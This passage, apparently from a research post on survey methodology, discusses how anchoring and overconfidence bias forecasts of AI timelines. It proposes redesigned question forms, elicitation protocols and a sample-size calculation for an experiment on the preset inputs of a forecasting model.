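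Scores on a test of anchoring improved by 0.70 standard deviations after the game and 0.80 after the video. Twelve weeks later, the improvements were still 0.63 and 0.66 among the 192 people who took the test again. These are standard deviations of people's changes in score, so the figures aren't comparable with the average effect in Schley and Weingarten's review. The game's personal feedback gave it an advantage over the video for another of the biases, but not for anchoring.

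The experiment had no untrained group, so practice with the tests may explain some of the improvement, even though the researchers rotated three versions of them. People also knew what the training was about, and may have learned to spot test questions about anchoring without becoming harder to anchor elsewhere. Clegg, McKernan and colleagues (2015) partly address this problem in *Effective mitigation of anchoring bias, projection bias, and representativeness bias*. An independent group confirmed the main finding about Clegg and colleagues' own training game, using tests whose content the game's developers had not seen.

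In a later field study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 290 graduate students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it measured bias. Because of the course schedule, some received the training before the case and others after it. Those trained beforehand were 19% less likely to choose the worse solution. However, the study tested confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, so it doesn't show that training against anchoring works outside the laboratory.

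Nobody seems to have tested whether such training changes AI timelines. It would also be a lot to ask of ESPAI's respondents, because a half-hour video would triple the roughly 15 minutes they spend on the survey. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so one training session could serve many surveys.

### Changing the form

Redesigning a form is easier than changing how forecasters respond to it. Hiding a slider's handle until someone touches the scale removes the starting position, but people then leave more questions unanswered on long scales. Random starting positions keep the handle visible, but whether they help depends on which positions the designers use.

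In the earlier invented example, the visitors' median forecast is 2056, and a fifth of them never move the slider. If half of the sliders start on 2040 and half on 2072, the recorded median is still 2056, because equal numbers of untouched answers fall on either side. If half start on 2040 and half on 2050, the recorded median is 2050, six years too early. Random starting positions average out the error only if they are balanced around the true median, which the survey is meant to find. They still let designers measure how far the starting position moved the answers.

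An empty text box has no starting position, tick marks or end points. ESPAI already uses boxes, and their main drawback is that some people typed absurdly large numbers of years. Asking separately whether the milestone will ever arrive should prevent many of those answers. Switching from a slider to a box may help only a little, since the development economics survey described earlier found little difference between them. Still, a box is a sensible choice when nobody knows where a slider should start.

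Other changes to the form address ranges that are too narrow. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided all possible answers into intervals, had people give a probability for each one, and calculated a range from those probabilities. In three experiments, people were much less overconfident than when they stated a range directly. Using the form also improved the ranges that people later stated directly.

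Partition dependence may have offset another bias here, since it widens ranges and most people's ranges are too narrow. The improvement on later questions, which had no intervals, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On a timeline form, though, partition dependence could also move the median.

Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues avoided fixed intervals in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). Their experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the truth lay between the limits. Giving the limits first should stop people from starting with a best guess and moving too little from it in each direction. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to 80% confidence, 68% contained the true value.

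The 79 experts in these studies predicted disease rates or the sizes of animal populations. In two of the studies, the procedure, which lets experts choose their own confidence level, reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations more than asking for limits at a fixed level, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18. The comparison did not test whether asking for the limits before the best guess helps.

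A designer still has to choose between asking for years and asking for probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people use both formats to forecast outcomes such as the rouble's exchange rate. In the probability format, people divided 100% between ranges of values. In the quantile format, they gave the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

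People's accuracy was much more consistent when they gave values than when they gave probabilities. The correlation between their accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for values and 0.26 for probabilities. But Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different rules, and their simulations suggest that the rule for probabilities is poor at separating good forecasters from bad ones. Consistent scores help an organiser identify good forecasters, but they don't show that a format is less biased.

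Some people also misunderstood the format that asked for values. They entered five numbers in descending order, or numbers that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. Software can catch these mistakes while the forecaster can still correct them.

### A private answer, then a discussion

Group procedures can stop forecasters from anchoring on one another while still letting them share useful information. One example is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues described in 2017. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private answer. The experts then see everyone's answers without names, discuss why the answers differ, and each give a second private answer. The organisers combine the second answers and don't require the group to agree.

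Discussion can correct misreadings of a question, which averaging can't. If half the group thinks "full automation" means that employers have replaced their workers, the average of the first answers mixes forecasts of two events. The experts may discover the misunderstanding when they explain their dates. They may also move towards a confident colleague, so organisers should keep the first answers. If the second answers are much closer together but nobody has mentioned new evidence or corrected a misreading, the agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts have improved.

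The Estimize experiment supports asking for a private answer first, because hiding other people's forecasts probably improved the crowd's average, but those forecasts were about company earnings. The XPT collected private forecasts about AI and other risks before its participants worked in teams. It didn't randomly assign anyone to a different procedure, so it can't show how much the private stage helped.

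### Several formats in one survey

AI Impacts found in its early surveys that seemingly minor differences in wording changed researchers' answers, so it has kept all the wordings in every later survey. Keeping them shows which results depend on the wording, though it doesn't make any individual answer less biased. For example, estimates of extinction risk were similar in every version, but the dates for HLMI depended heavily on the format.

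ESPAI then combines the two groups' forecasts, which averages over the format effect. The combined date is a sensible summary if one format makes forecasts too early and the other makes them too late by a similar amount. If both make forecasts too late, the combined date is also too late. Readers can see how much of the disagreement comes from the format if the survey also publishes each format's date and the spread of individual answers within it.

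Asking the same person in both formats might remove the effect. If the two answers conflict, an interviewer or a web page can point this out and ask which one, if either, the person still believes.

People may split the difference just to finish the survey, or defend whichever answer they gave first. A survey can check for this by randomizing the order of the formats. If final answers still depend on which format came first, the procedure hasn't fully removed the effect. Zhu and colleagues showed that people will answer the same questions in two formats, but they separated the two formats by several surveys and didn't ask anyone to reconcile their answers.

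### One question, redesigned

ESPAI's question about full automation of labor (FAOL) is a good candidate for redesign because it follows several questions about specific jobs and many readers seem to miss the instruction about feasibility. A new version could work as follows.

| Step | What the form does | Why | Tested on AI timelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the FAOL question before any questions about particular jobs, for a random half of people | Earlier answers may act as anchors or as useful reminders | No |
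| 2 | Repeats "feasible, even if nobody has adopted it" beside every answer box | People may confuse ability with use | No |
| 3 | Asks for the chance that FAOL will ever be feasible | Some people have no honest year to give for a 90% chance | No |
| 4 | Asks for an early year, a late year and a middle year in empty boxes, then for confidence in the range | Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' results, and the problems with sliders | No |
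| 5 | Asks for the chance of FAOL by three listed years | The two formats give different dates | Yes, but on different people |
| 6 | Asks for one reason it could come sooner and one reason it could come later | Mussweiler and colleagues' results | No |
| 7 | Shows any conflict between the answers and asks for a final forecast | A person can correct an inconsistency that an average would hide | No |

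The form shows earlier survey results and the crowd forecast only at the end. Half of the respondents do step 5 before step 4, so analysts can check whether the order matters. The listed years also vary at random, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Some respondents see 2035, 2045 and 2065, and others see 2045, 2065 and 2105.

A respondent might give FAOL an 80% chance of ever being feasible. If it does become feasible, she is 80% confident that the date will fall between 2033 and 2090, and thinks it is equally likely to fall before or after 2045. These answers imply a 40% chance by 2045 (80% × 50%), but when asked for that chance directly, she writes 25%.

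She then writes that AI might speed up its own development, and that robots might remain too expensive for many kinds of manual work. The form shows her the 40% and the 25% together, without recommending either. She decides that she had forgotten about manual work when she chose 2045, and settles on 30%. The survey stores all three numbers. If it stored only the last one, nobody could later check whether people had reconsidered or had just picked a number in between.

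An organisation that wants to score its forecasters will need forecasts it can check before FAOL arrives. titotal proposed that LEAP ask what share of the panel would recognize rapid progress if it happened. A similar question about FAOL would distinguish forecasters who doubt that machines will be able to do every job from those who doubt that the panel would agree that machines could.

The redesigned question takes longer to answer than the present one, and its results wouldn't be comparable with those from 2016 onwards. ESPAI could continue that record by giving the new version to a random quarter of respondents and the old version to the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how much the whole redesign changes forecasts, but ESPAI would have to randomize individual steps as well to find out which one was responsible.

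### A test of a model's presets

The experiment proposed earlier on the Direct Approach model would test whether an interactive model's presets influence its users. It would randomly assign visitors to see either Epoch AI's original presets, which gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, or the superforecasters' inputs, which gave 38%. A third group would forecast without seeing the model, as a baseline for judging which set moved people more.

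The main outcome would be each visitor's own probability of transformative AI by 2050, typed into an empty box after leaving the model. The effect of the presets would be the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the 32-point difference between the model's results. Visitors would answer again a week later without reopening the model, to help distinguish a changed belief from a number that was still fresh in their minds when they first answered.

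To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

people in each group. Suppose visitors' probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points, a figure that a small pilot could check. The number of people then depends heavily on how large an effect the experimenters expect.

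| Expected effect | Difference between groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect in Schley and Weingarten's review | 25 points | 23 |
| The same pull as in the study of Iowa doctors (0.34) | 10.9 points | 120 |
| That pull a week later, if it fades like the recession anchor | 3.2 points | 1,400 |

An experiment with 23 people in each group would be much too small, because the published average effect is inflated and comes mostly from studies that made people compare their answer with the anchor. Visitors to a forecasting model only have to look at its result. It is safer to plan the experiment around answers given a week later, which requires 1,400 people in each group. About a fifth of Morewedge and colleagues' participants didn't return for the follow-up, and allowing for a similar loss raises the number to about 1,750.

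The same experiment could test a remedy by having a random half of the visitors enter a private forecast before they open the model. If this halved the immediate pull, from 10.9 points to about 5.4, detecting the reduction would take about eight times as many people in each group as detecting the original pull. The number rises fourfold because the reduction is half as large as the pull, and doubles again because the experiment compares two differences, each with its own random error. It would need about 950 people in each of four groups, or 3,800 in total, not counting those who never see the model.

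If visitors are pulled less by the preset inputs after making a private forecast, they may be sticking to their first number to seem consistent, even when the model's results are a good reason to change it. Some movement is also reasonable, because both sets of inputs contain real information. The experimenters could therefore truthfully tell another group that a coin flip had decided which of two published sets of inputs they would see, and offer to show them the other. If the pull largely disappeared in that group, model websites could open with two contrasting results side by side instead of a single preset date.
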